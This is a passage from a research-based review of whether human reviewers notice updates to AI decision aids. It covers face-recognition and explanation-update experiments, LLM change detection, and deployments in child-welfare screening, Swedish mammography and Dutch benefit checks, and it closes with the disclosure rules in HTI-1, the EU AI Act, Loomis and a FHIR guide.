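The moderator on the invented screen would not need a version number if changes in the AI were obvious from its suggestions. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can notice such changes. Their task came from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where users identify people in historical photographs. The user submits a portrait, face-recognition software returns a ranked list of similar faces with confidence scores, and the user decides whether any of them is the same person.

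The researchers used two of Microsoft's face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. On the photos in the study, the new model found more of the true matches (76% against 54%) and ranked them higher. The update also changed what a fixed confidence cut-off meant. With a cut-off of 50%, the old model returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the new one returned 20.

The online experiment had 252 participants. Each did eight searches, and the software randomly chose one of the two models for each search. From the second search on, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. To help them, the screen showed the number of results, the response time and their own accuracy rating for both searches. Their 1,764 judgements were right 48.87% of the time.

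| What had happened | Judged that the model had changed | Judged that it was the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model had changed | 56.98% | 43.02% |
| The model was the same | 61.62% | 38.38% |

The table in Mohanty and colleagues' paper suggests that participants mostly tended to answer "changed", since they did so slightly more often when the model was the same than when it had changed. The paper instead concludes that people were better at identifying changes than at recognising that nothing had changed. The percentages also imply that the model had changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so someone who always answered "changed" would have been right more often than the participants.

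People missed a change that cut the list of results from hundreds to a couple of dozen, perhaps because nearly every search also used a different photo. Some photos have more lookalikes than others, so a short list need not mean a new model. Neither the number of results nor the response time had a detectable effect on people's judgements, even though the researchers slowed one model by 12 seconds for some participants.

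People relied on how accurate the AI had seemed in the two searches, which depended heavily on what they had found. Each face they judged to be a match raised their rating by about 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and each one they judged to be a different person lowered it by about 7. A photo with no true match in the database could therefore make an unchanged model look worse. Reviewers face the same difficulty, because cases in a queue differ and a run of hard ones can look like a decline in the AI.

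Participants rated the new model higher on average (33.6 against 18.3), without knowing which model they were using. The difference was clear across about 2,000 ratings but too small for one person to recognise from one search to the next. A platform that collected quick ratings from all its reviewers might detect a change that none of them could notice alone, though the study didn't test this.

### Changed behaviour without awareness

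The model affected what participants did even though they could not identify it. With the new model, they spent 16.7 seconds less on each search, scrolled past 11.6 fewer faces and examined one fewer in detail. When they did examine a face, they took slightly longer, and their odds of declaring a match were 46% higher.

Their accuracy changed less.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
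| True matches in the results that people found | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| Declared matches that were right | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| False matches when the results held no true one | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Mohanty and colleagues describe the improvement as minimal, but their measure leaves out part of the new model's advantage. It counts only the true matches that appeared in the results, and the new model's results included more of them, so the person and AI together may have improved more than the table shows.

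Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how people searched. Those who believed it scrolled past about two more faces, but they examined no more of them and took no longer. If the same held for reviewers, telling them that the AI had changed would not be enough to make them check more carefully. The evidence is weak, however, because participants said whether they thought the model had changed only after finishing the search, and their suspicion may have come too late to affect it.

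The participants also had little chance to get used to either model. They did not improve over the seven comparisons, but Mohanty and colleagues think people who worked with one model for longer might get better at noticing a change.

### Ten users who could switch between two models

The second study by Mohanty and colleagues involved experienced users. In April 2023 the website added the new model alongside the old one, with a button to switch between their results. Ten active users investigated ten photos each over two weeks and kept a diary. They knew which model was "old" and which was "new", but nobody told them how the models differed.

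Most users preferred the new model overall. For individual photos, they chose the new model 54 times, the old one 27 times and both 19 times. Some liked the short lists because they found it too daunting to scroll through hundreds of faces. Others enjoyed the search or wanted more candidates. One user found a match that was ranked second on the old model's list but missing from the new model's. The user could see this negative flip only because both versions were available for the same photo, and a reviewer who sees one version at a time cannot make that comparison.

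The users also formed theories about how the models worked, many of them conflicting. One thought the new model relied mostly on facial hair, another on the eyes and the shape of the nose, and a third on hairstyle. Two believed the old model took the soldiers' caps into account. One concluded that the new model could read words written on the photos. Some called the old model slower. Both models took the same time to return results, but the old one produced longer lists, which took longer to look through.

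A wrong theory about what has changed can affect later decisions. A moderator who sees a new model get three sarcastic comments right may decide that it "understands sarcasm now" and stop checking sarcastic comments. The study had ten volunteers who chose their own photos, so it can't show how common such theories are. But the volunteers knew the old model well and were told plainly that there was a new one, and they still disagreed about what had changed.

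Mohanty and colleagues conclude that labels such as "old" and "new" are not enough. They suggest describing an update by its effect on the user's work, for example whether decisions will be faster, instead of saying only that accuracy has improved. They would also like developers to publish results from simulated versions of the users' task, not just from standard tests. They didn't test any of these suggestions in their studies. In the diary study, they kept the models' test results from the users to avoid influencing them.

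### When the explanation changes but the suggestion doesn't

If an AI gives reasons for its suggestions, a change in those reasons might also reveal an update. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed the reasons but kept the suggestions the same. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 15 cases with one version of an AI and another 15 with an updated version. Between the two halves, everyone saw a message that the model was updating and had to wait for it to finish. They never learned whether their answers were right.

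For each case, the screen highlighted the two facts that most influenced the AI's prediction. After the update, one group saw the same two facts that the old model would have highlighted. A second group usually saw one of them replaced, and a third usually saw both replaced. The updated models all made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from which facts were highlighted.

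In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. Most knew little about mushrooms. The changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often participants agreed with the AI, how much they said they trusted it or how satisfied they were.

The other two experiments, with 394 and 412 people, were about whether borrowers would default on a loan. People in a pilot study had said that income, credit score and loan size were relevant, but the borrower's state and the month of the loan were not. After the update, the explanations shifted from irrelevant facts to relevant ones in one experiment, and from relevant facts to irrelevant ones in the other. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between people who saw the largest change and those who saw none.

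| Explanations after the update | Change in satisfaction | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| More sensible | +0.38 | +0.27 |
| Less sensible | −0.39 | −0.20 |

The effects on trust had borderline statistical significance. People again showed no reliable change in how often they agreed with the AI, even though Wang and Yin had made the differences in the explanations unusually large. A platform that judged an update by asking reviewers how they felt about it could therefore approve or reject a model because of its explanations, even though its suggestions were identical and reviewers acted on them as before.

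Noticing the change depended on understanding the old model. The researchers chose the first 15 cases so that the AI's explanations followed only three patterns, then asked participants one question about each pattern. Only 27% to 29% answered all three correctly, and in the loan experiments it was mainly these people who noticed that the explanations had changed. A reviewer would have far more than three patterns to remember.

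Among people who had understood the old model, those who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think the updated model was more accurate, although every version had made the same predictions. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect an update to be better, as they do a new generation of a product. This finding is a correlation between people's impressions, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

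### A version number, a notice and a statement of what changed

The experiments by Wang and Yin and the online experiment by Mohanty and colleagues don't show the effect of announcing an update, because Wang and Yin told all their participants about it and Mohanty and colleagues told none of theirs. No published experiment appears to have varied a label giving the model, prompt or policy version beside suggestions that a reviewer has to accept or reject. Evidence about such labels therefore has to come from studies of related questions.

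The invented screen could tell the moderator about an update in three ways:

- a bare version number: "Model version: guard-2026-10-01"
- a notice of change: "The model changed on 1 October"
- a statement of effects: "Since 1 October, the model has caught more threats, but it more often suggests removing comments that quote abuse in order to report it"

A moderator who sees only a version number has to notice that the date differs from last week's and then work out whether the change matters. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants chose between ten AI systems, and it suggests that people can judge little from an unfamiliar name alone.

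The version number can also stay the same when the AI's behaviour changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that suppliers may change the software and hardware behind a fixed version name, or modify the model to block a new kind of misuse. It adds that the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with altered standing instructions on three occasions in 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further causes, including model compression and faults that send requests to the wrong server. A version line would show none of these changes unless someone updated it.

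Software is better suited than reviewers to detecting such changes. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares token probabilities over time and can detect even a single extra step of training, if the supplier returns those probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the generated text instead. It argues that suppliers should document every change and that, until they do, developers can use detection to decide where to start looking when an application goes wrong. But it concedes that knowing only that a model has changed is of limited value for many uses. Detection software could trigger a notice on the moderator's screen, but people would still have to find out how the change affected the suggestions.

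A notice can at least prompt people to explore. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyses the chat records of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they were wording their requests in nearly fixed ways, but in their first sessions with GPT-4 their wording became about as varied as a typical beginner's. However, these people had chosen to try a new model and could experiment freely, while a moderator with a queue to clear has less reason to experiment.

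A notice that the AI has changed may also make people trust it more, whether or not that trust is warranted. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that merely telling users about an update can help restore trust after the AI has failed, and Zhang and colleagues, who found that users often keep their trust when an update makes the AI worse. Mohanty and colleagues warn that people may favour a model because it is labelled "new". Announcing an "improved model" could therefore increase overreliance just when reviewers' knowledge of the AI is least reliable.

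Only the statement of effects shows reviewers which suggestions to check. Suppose that in the example of 100 cases, the six new mistakes all fall among 15 comments that quote abuse. Under the game's payments, a reviewer who carries on as before earns $2.00. One who reads a notice that doesn't describe the effects, and then works out every case alone, earns nothing. One who knows about these comments, works out those 15 alone and otherwise carries on as before earns $2.60. The statement thus recovers half of the $1.20 lost to the update, before the reviewer has learned anything from experience.

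Such a statement is hard to write because, as Bansal and colleagues note, an update can arbitrarily change where an AI makes mistakes, and the changes often can't be summarized in a way people can understand. Suppliers may also issue updates so often that reviewers would have to keep relearning. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing calibrated confidence as well, since a low score on a new mistake would warn the reviewer without any announcement. Sheng and Lu found that a new model's confidence only partly predicts new mistakes, so this would catch only some of them. Wang and Yin propose highlighting which parts of an explanation have changed and saying why, but they haven't tested this either.

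How much of the statement already exists depends on whether the policy, the prompt or the model changed. When a platform changes its policy, the people who wrote the new rule can say which posts it affects and which way the decision should now go. A prompt edit can also be read, but nobody can tell from the new wording which suggestions will flip. For a new model, there may be nothing to read beyond the supplier's general claims. After a prompt or model change, the platform therefore has to look through the suggestions that flipped in its own tests for a pattern that reviewers could recognise.

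## Reviewers and AI scores in systems already in use

In the experiments, researchers decided what people saw and usually knew the right answers. They have less control when studying working systems, but these studies include conditions that short experiments leave out, such as managers who count overrides and software that breaks. Three deployments are documented well enough to show what reviewers saw: a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, breast-cancer screening in Sweden and the checking of childcare benefits in the Netherlands. In all three, the AI's score ranked cases by risk but did not indicate how likely a suggestion was to be right.

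### A score from 1 to 20 at a child-abuse hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since 2016 the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records about the people named in the report and displays a score from 1 to 20.

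*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the original version worked. One model estimated the chance that a child would later have to live outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The tool converted each estimate into a rank from 1 to 20, with 20 for the riskiest twentieth, and displayed the highest rank across both models and all the children in the report. A score of 20 therefore meant that at least one child was in the riskiest twentieth for at least one of the two outcomes, though not that the child was certain to come to harm. The screener couldn't tell from the score alone which child or which risk had produced it.

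If any child's rank for living outside the home was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. Staff could override the label only with a supervisor's approval, and they had to write down their reasons, according to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers observed and interviewed nine of the hotline's screeners and four of its supervisors.

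### When the hotline's scores were wrong

A software fault caused false scores to be shown to people who handle reports of child abuse, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. Some of the tool's database queries returned zero instead of a count or a "yes", so the model was missing parts of some families' histories. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

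De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the screen had shown. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

| Type of report | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Correct score deserved the "mandatory" label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score deserved the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed the label | 66% |
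| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed 11–15, but the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11–15, other reports | about 30% |

The first two rows suggest that staff paid attention to the tool. Staff investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. But they didn't follow the tool blindly. When the correct score qualified for the label, they were about equally likely to investigate the report whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed rank for living outside the home was more than 12 points too low.

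They were less successful with reports whose scores were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated these reports about as often as others with the same displayed score. They also investigated more than half of the reports that had the label by mistake, although some of those probably deserved it for other reasons.

Caseworkers' later decisions support the staff's judgement. After an investigation, a caseworker decides whether the family should receive services, and Kawakami and colleagues say that caseworkers don't see the score. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11–15, caseworkers accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, but only 15% of the others. The same check is impossible for families the county didn't investigate.

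The good result is most likely due to staff having better information than the model. The fault affected the data used for the score, but screeners could still open the correct records and had also heard the call. The result is therefore less reassuring about other kinds of error. If a model misjudges a family from correct data, the records will show the error less clearly.

Screeners may have decided from the call and the records, as they had before 2016, without recognising that the scores were wrong. Part of the pattern could also arise because the decision to investigate sometimes raised the "correct" score. The researchers calculated these scores later, when some records had changed, for example because the county had identified a different person as the perpetrator, and an investigation can uncover such facts. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had much less effect than the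 fault.

The screen showed none of the data behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that displaying it might have helped staff discover the fault, since a screener who knew of five earlier reports would have seen a zero on the screen. But it might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop opening the original records, making them more likely to miss dangerous cases.

They also wonder whether people who had never worked without the tool would do as well. When the screeners were interviewed, about five years after the tool was introduced, at least four of the nine had never done the job without it. Some evidence from medicine suggests that unaided skill can decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' unassisted detection of growths in the bowel fell from 28.4% to 22.4% once they routinely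 used AI. A single study of this design can't show that the AI caused the decline.

### What hotline staff knew about the tool

The county published documents about the model online but deliberately told its staff little. Its managers feared that screeners who knew how the model worked would enter data selectively to get the score they wanted. Six of the 13 staff described some basic training years earlier in how to run the tool, but few of the 13 remembered being told which facts it used.

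Screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool worked. They bet on what a score would be before running it, or ran it without a family member and then again with that person included. Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting beliefs with the model's documentation.

| What many staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
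| More people in the report means a higher score | True for parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | True for some records, but it no longer used welfare records |

These beliefs influenced decisions. Screeners who thought repeated reports had pushed up a score would discount it if the callers seemed to be separated parents reporting each other out of spite. In another case, staff overrode a high score because it seemed to reflect the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The model couldn't account for either circumstance. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who disregarded a prison sentence from ten years earlier, and reports that staff decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's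 scores.

But staff could also be wrong about the tool, partly because it had changed. In 2018 the county added the type of allegation to the model, as staff had wanted, and in November of that year it removed public welfare records. When Kawakami and colleagues interviewed staff, one supervisor still listed public assistance among the things that raised the score. Two supervisors and a screener doubted that the allegation had much effect. Another screener told the researchers that it had none, then reran the tool on a case with new allegations and saw the score rise.

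It is unclear whether these people had missed an announcement, forgotten it or guessed how the tool worked. There appears to be no published study of how the county told staff about the 2018 changes or any later version. Still, this is the closest evidence from working systems on version labels, and it favours a short statement of what has changed. The sentence "the score no longer uses welfare records" would have corrected the supervisor's belief, which a version number would not have done, and it reveals too little about the model to help anyone manipulate it.

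The county's worry about manipulation had some basis. One participant who knew that the allegation type affected the score was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly. A notice about that change could therefore have affected the data staff entered as well as their understanding.

Staff had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. After deciding against an investigation, they would probably hear about the family again only if someone made another report. When they sent a case on, caseworkers sometimes complained that it hadn't been worth investigating. Staff could comment on scores they thought were wrong, but seldom got a useful reply. Several said the replies merely defended the score, and some had stopped commenting.

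Staff were also under pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the mandatory label, and some staff said they had followed the label against their own judgement. Some also thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, so the independence that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured in data up to 2017 may since have weakened. An organisation that measures only how often reviewers accept AI suggestions can't tell this kind of compliance from trust.

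Screeners could also disagree with the model because it predicted events over two years, while they wanted to know whether a child was safe now. A screener could therefore override an accurate prediction for a good reason, and a more detailed score would not have removed the disagreement.

### Breast screening with a score from 1 to 10

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden gives much stronger evidence about results, because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

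The radiologists in the AI group also had the software's score and its marks on suspicious parts of the image. A mark can be wrong even when the score is right. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI system with the same ten-point scale and checked separately whether it had located the cancer correctly.

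Sánchez gives the results from the trial's latest analyses.

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

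The AI procedure found 29% more cancers than the standard procedure, and in both groups about 15 in 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. It also reduced the number of readings by 44%. If every mammogram in the standard group was read exactly twice, about 12% of those in the AI group were read a second time.

The small difference in the number of cancers that appeared between screenings could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out a substantial increase in these cancers, and it did. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number that appeared before the next screening fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped the women, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm.

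*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the more optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This makes a benefit plausible, but the trial didn't measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why the trial can't show the effect of displaying the score

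The AI procedure differed from the standard one in at least three ways: the software decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, the radiologists saw a score, and they saw marks on the image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes the software's role in MASAI as sorting examinations and supporting the radiologists' decisions. Any of these three differences could have increased the number of cancers found. A radiologist may have noticed a tumour because of a mark, looked longer because of a score of 10, or had more time because there were fewer mammograms to read.

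The workload fell because most mammograms were read only once, which software can arrange without showing the radiologist anything.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also suggests that detection can improve without a visible score. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the software acted as a third reader. Cases with an AI risk score above a set limit went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading. The study can't show whether displaying the score would have helped further.

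To isolate the effect of the display, a trial would have to sort all the mammograms in the same way and show the score to only half the radiologists. It would need further groups to separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. MASAI is good evidence for using the whole procedure, but it doesn't show that putting a risk score beside each comment will make moderators more accurate.

MASAI's average result could also include some harmful effects. In some of the laboratory evidence that Sánchez reviews, accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong or the AI missed a cancer. A misleading low score in MASAI might have made some radiologists less careful while the AI's marks helped others enough to outweigh the loss.

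The result applies to the software version used in the trial, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. A score of 9 may therefore mean something different after an update, even though the scale and the rule are unchanged. The higher percentage alone doesn't show that version 2.1 is better, since it could also result from giving a 10 to more women overall, including healthy ones. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of the cancers that had appeared between screenings.

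Radiologists may have had information that the software lacked, such as earlier mammograms or a woman's symptoms, but the trial's main results don't isolate its effect. Radiologists can also learn from some of their mistakes. Further tests soon reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer may not appear for a year or more. At the rate in the AI group, about eight of every 5,000 mammograms a radiologist read would be from women whose cancer appeared before the next screening. Not all eight would be mistakes. Lång and colleagues had two experienced radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 such women and separate those with visible signs of cancer from those with none.

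### Dutch officials who weren't told why a case was flagged

About 583,000 households in the Netherlands receive a childcare benefit. In 2013 the tax authority, which administers the benefit, adopted a "risk classification model" to find inaccurate applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, drawing mainly on the work of the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary inquiry.

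The model compared each application with past ones that officials had classified as correct or incorrect. It gave points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Being selected for review was enough to stop a family's payments. The official could then label the applicant a fraudster, but had no information about why the score was high.

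One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in its report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who saw only that an application was high-risk couldn't know whether the score reflected a doubtful invoice or the applicant's nationality.

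The Dutch official could look at documents that the model might not have used and could ask parents for more. In Allegheny County, extra information of this kind helped screeners correct the score. But Dutch officials had no indication of which part of an application to check, and when parents asked what was wrong or missing, the tax authority often didn't answer. Amnesty International doesn't establish that the authority stayed silent because its officials didn't know. Either way, a parent who gets no explanation can't easily supply the fact that would clear up a mistake.

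It was also hard for officials to learn about errors. They didn't see the applications the model had approved, and families spent years trying to prove they had done nothing wrong. An official's mistake could have made the model worse, because applications that resembled ones already classified as inaccurate got higher scores. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that the model's ability to adapt from experience created a "discriminatory loop".

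The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh rules and financial pressure contributed to this, along with an unexplained score. A missing signature could cost a family all the benefits it had received. The tax authority assumed, without checking, that people who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. It also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. An official who knew why an application had a high score would still have worked under these rules and this pressure.

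Officials might not have objected if the screen had listed nationality as a reason. Some of them searched for applicants by nationality themselves, outside the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. Seeing "not a Dutch citizen" beside a high score might have confirmed a suspicion these officials already held.

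## What laws and technical standards require to be shown or recorded

The Dutch officials could see that an application was high-risk but not why. Some laws and technical standards now require developers to tell users much more about an AI system, or at least to keep the information on file. These documents show what authorities and engineers believe reviewers and auditors need, but they are not evidence that the information improves decisions. An American agency has proposed dropping one of the requirements, partly because it knows of no such evidence.

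### The American rule on predictive tools in health records

The US government certifies electronic health record software. In January 2024 it published a rule, HTI-1, that added requirements for predictive tools built into that software. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a summary for governance teams, describes these tools as functions that use AI or machine learning to produce a risk score, recommendation or alert about a particular patient. Certification is voluntary, but almost all non-federal acute care hospitals and roughly three in four office-based doctors use certified software, according to a comment letter from the California Department of Justice (2026).

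Developers must disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. The agency compares this disclosure to a nutrition label and also calls it a "model card". Most of the facts concern the tool's purpose, training data and fairness. Those most similar to the version line on the invented screen concern validity and updates.

| Subject | What the developer has to describe |
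|---|---|
| Validity in tests | Results on data from the same source as the training data, and on outside data |
| Validity in use | How and how often someone checks it, and the results on local data |
| Updates | How and how often the developer updates the tool |
| Corrections | How and how often the developer corrects the tool's performance after finding a problem |

None of the 31 attributes identifies the version in use. A hospital can learn from them that the developer updates a tool every six months, but not whether yesterday's risk score came from the old model or the new one. They also describe the tool as a whole, so they contain no confidence score for an individual patient.

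The rule also does not require any of this information to appear beside the risk score. The software must let "a limited set of identified users" open the descriptions, which could mean every clinician or only a few administrators. For some attributes, including results on outside and local data, the software may show that the information is not available. Results on local data would be among the most useful to a reviewer, because a tool's accuracy depends on the mix of cases it receives.

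### The proposal to remove the requirement

In December 2025 the agency published a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes. The proposal is part of a wider deregulation that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

In the proposal, as quoted in the California letter, the agency argues that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that there is no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator has opened one. It also knows of no research showing that the requirement has helped health care organisations evaluate AI or use it well. Its other reasons are that competing technology companies don't face the same duty, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

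California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, replies in the letter that health care providers do want this information. His office has been questioning hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. Many said they relied on the vendor's judgement that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how the vendor had built it. Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.

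This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't answer the agency's point about use, since people can value transparency and never open a model card. Bonta gives no count of how often clinicians open the attributes, and nobody else appears to have published one, so it's unclear whether clinicians ignore them. Use may depend heavily on where the software puts the information. For example, the fact-checkers studied by Warren and colleagues opened documents on the same page far more often than people in earlier studies followed outside links.

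Michael Craige, a company founder, argues instead in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the agency has misunderstood who the attributes are for. In his view, they were mainly meant for hospital buyers, compliance staff and quality committees, who need a standard minimum of information to compare vendors and audit the tools they have bought. Without it, each hospital would have to make its own enquiries about every algorithm.

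An experiment by Erlei and colleagues fits this argument. Showing people the test accuracy of ten AI systems helped because they chose better systems. A hospital's buyer also chooses between systems, but a nurse at the bedside has only the tool the hospital bought. The 31 attributes are also the same for every patient, so they can't show the nurse which alerts are wrong. Both sides could therefore be right, because clinicians may hardly use the attributes while hospitals could still lose something of value without them.

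The requirement also helps hospitals comply with federal anti-discrimination rules, under which they must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. Bonta argues that this would be much harder without model cards. He would revise the cards where providers find them hard to use, rather than abolish them. Craige would make them machine-readable and versioned so that hospitals could check them continuously, which would bring hospitals closer to knowing when a tool had changed.

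The comment period has closed, but when The Regulatory Review published Craige's article on 6 August 2026, the proposal was not yet final and the 2024 requirement was still law.

### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy and many medical devices that contain AI. The high-risk list does not include moderating a social network or reviewing code, so the Act's rules on human oversight will matter more to loan officers and clinicians than to moderators and programmers.

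Three of its articles bear on what a reviewer can find out:

- Article 12 covers logs. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works.
- Article 13 covers instructions for use, which the provider gives to the organisation that uses the system. They must state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could create risks, how to interpret the output, and what maintenance and software updates it needs.
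- Article 14 covers human oversight. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

None of these articles requires a confidence score or a version number beside a suggestion. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires suitable "human-machine interface tools", but it lets the provider choose them. A provider might display a confidence band to help people interpret the output, or might instead explain the output in a manual or a training course.

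Article 12 is almost as general, listing specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention recording the version, although it would be hard to detect a substantial modification from a log without some record of it.

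These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Written cautions for judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court went further than these articles and required specific text to accompany a score. The case concerned a sentencing report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The report showed each risk as a bar on a scale from 1 to 10. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that the judge's use of the scores had violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's developer kept its method secret.

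The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any sentencing report with COMPAS scores to include written cautions, among them:

- The company has treated its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the facts.
- The scores come from data on groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
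- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

The last caution is similar to HTI-1's attribute on local validity. The court expected the list of cautions to change with the research, so the results of a Wisconsin study could replace that caution.

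The cautions probably do little to help a judge decide how much weight to give a score, because they are the same in every report and don't indicate whether a particular score is too high or too low. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, even a specific warning that the AI was overconfident, combined with feedback, hardly improved decisions. Judges may take a warning more seriously than paid volunteers do, but the court based its order on a judgement about fairness to defendants, not on a test of the wording.

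### A draft standard for health records

Engineers have specified what to record in much more detail than legislators have. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, publishes FHIR, a common format for exchanging health records. In FHIR, each item, such as a lab result or a care plan, is a separate record. HL7's draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, describes how to mark records that AI has created or changed.

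| Fact | How software records it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | A standard label on the record | Yes |
| Model and version | A description of the AI system, with a version field | No |
| Training data and other background | A model card | No |
| Prompt | A document with its own version field | No |
| Patient data the AI received | Links to those records | No |
| Confidence | A field for the certainty of the AI's conclusion | No |
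| Human check | The identity of the person who verified the output | No |

The compulsory label does not show how much of the record the AI wrote or whether a clinician reviewed it. Software can also label individual parts of the record, such as the conclusion of a diagnostic report. Whether the label appears depends on the system that produces the record, and the guide offers no way to detect undeclared AI use.

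Everything else goes into a separate provenance record, which describes how the data was produced. The prompt field suits prompt templates well. A hospital that reuses one prompt for many patients can store it once and link to it from each provenance record, as the guide's developers explained in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), an account of a public meeting on 6 August 2026.

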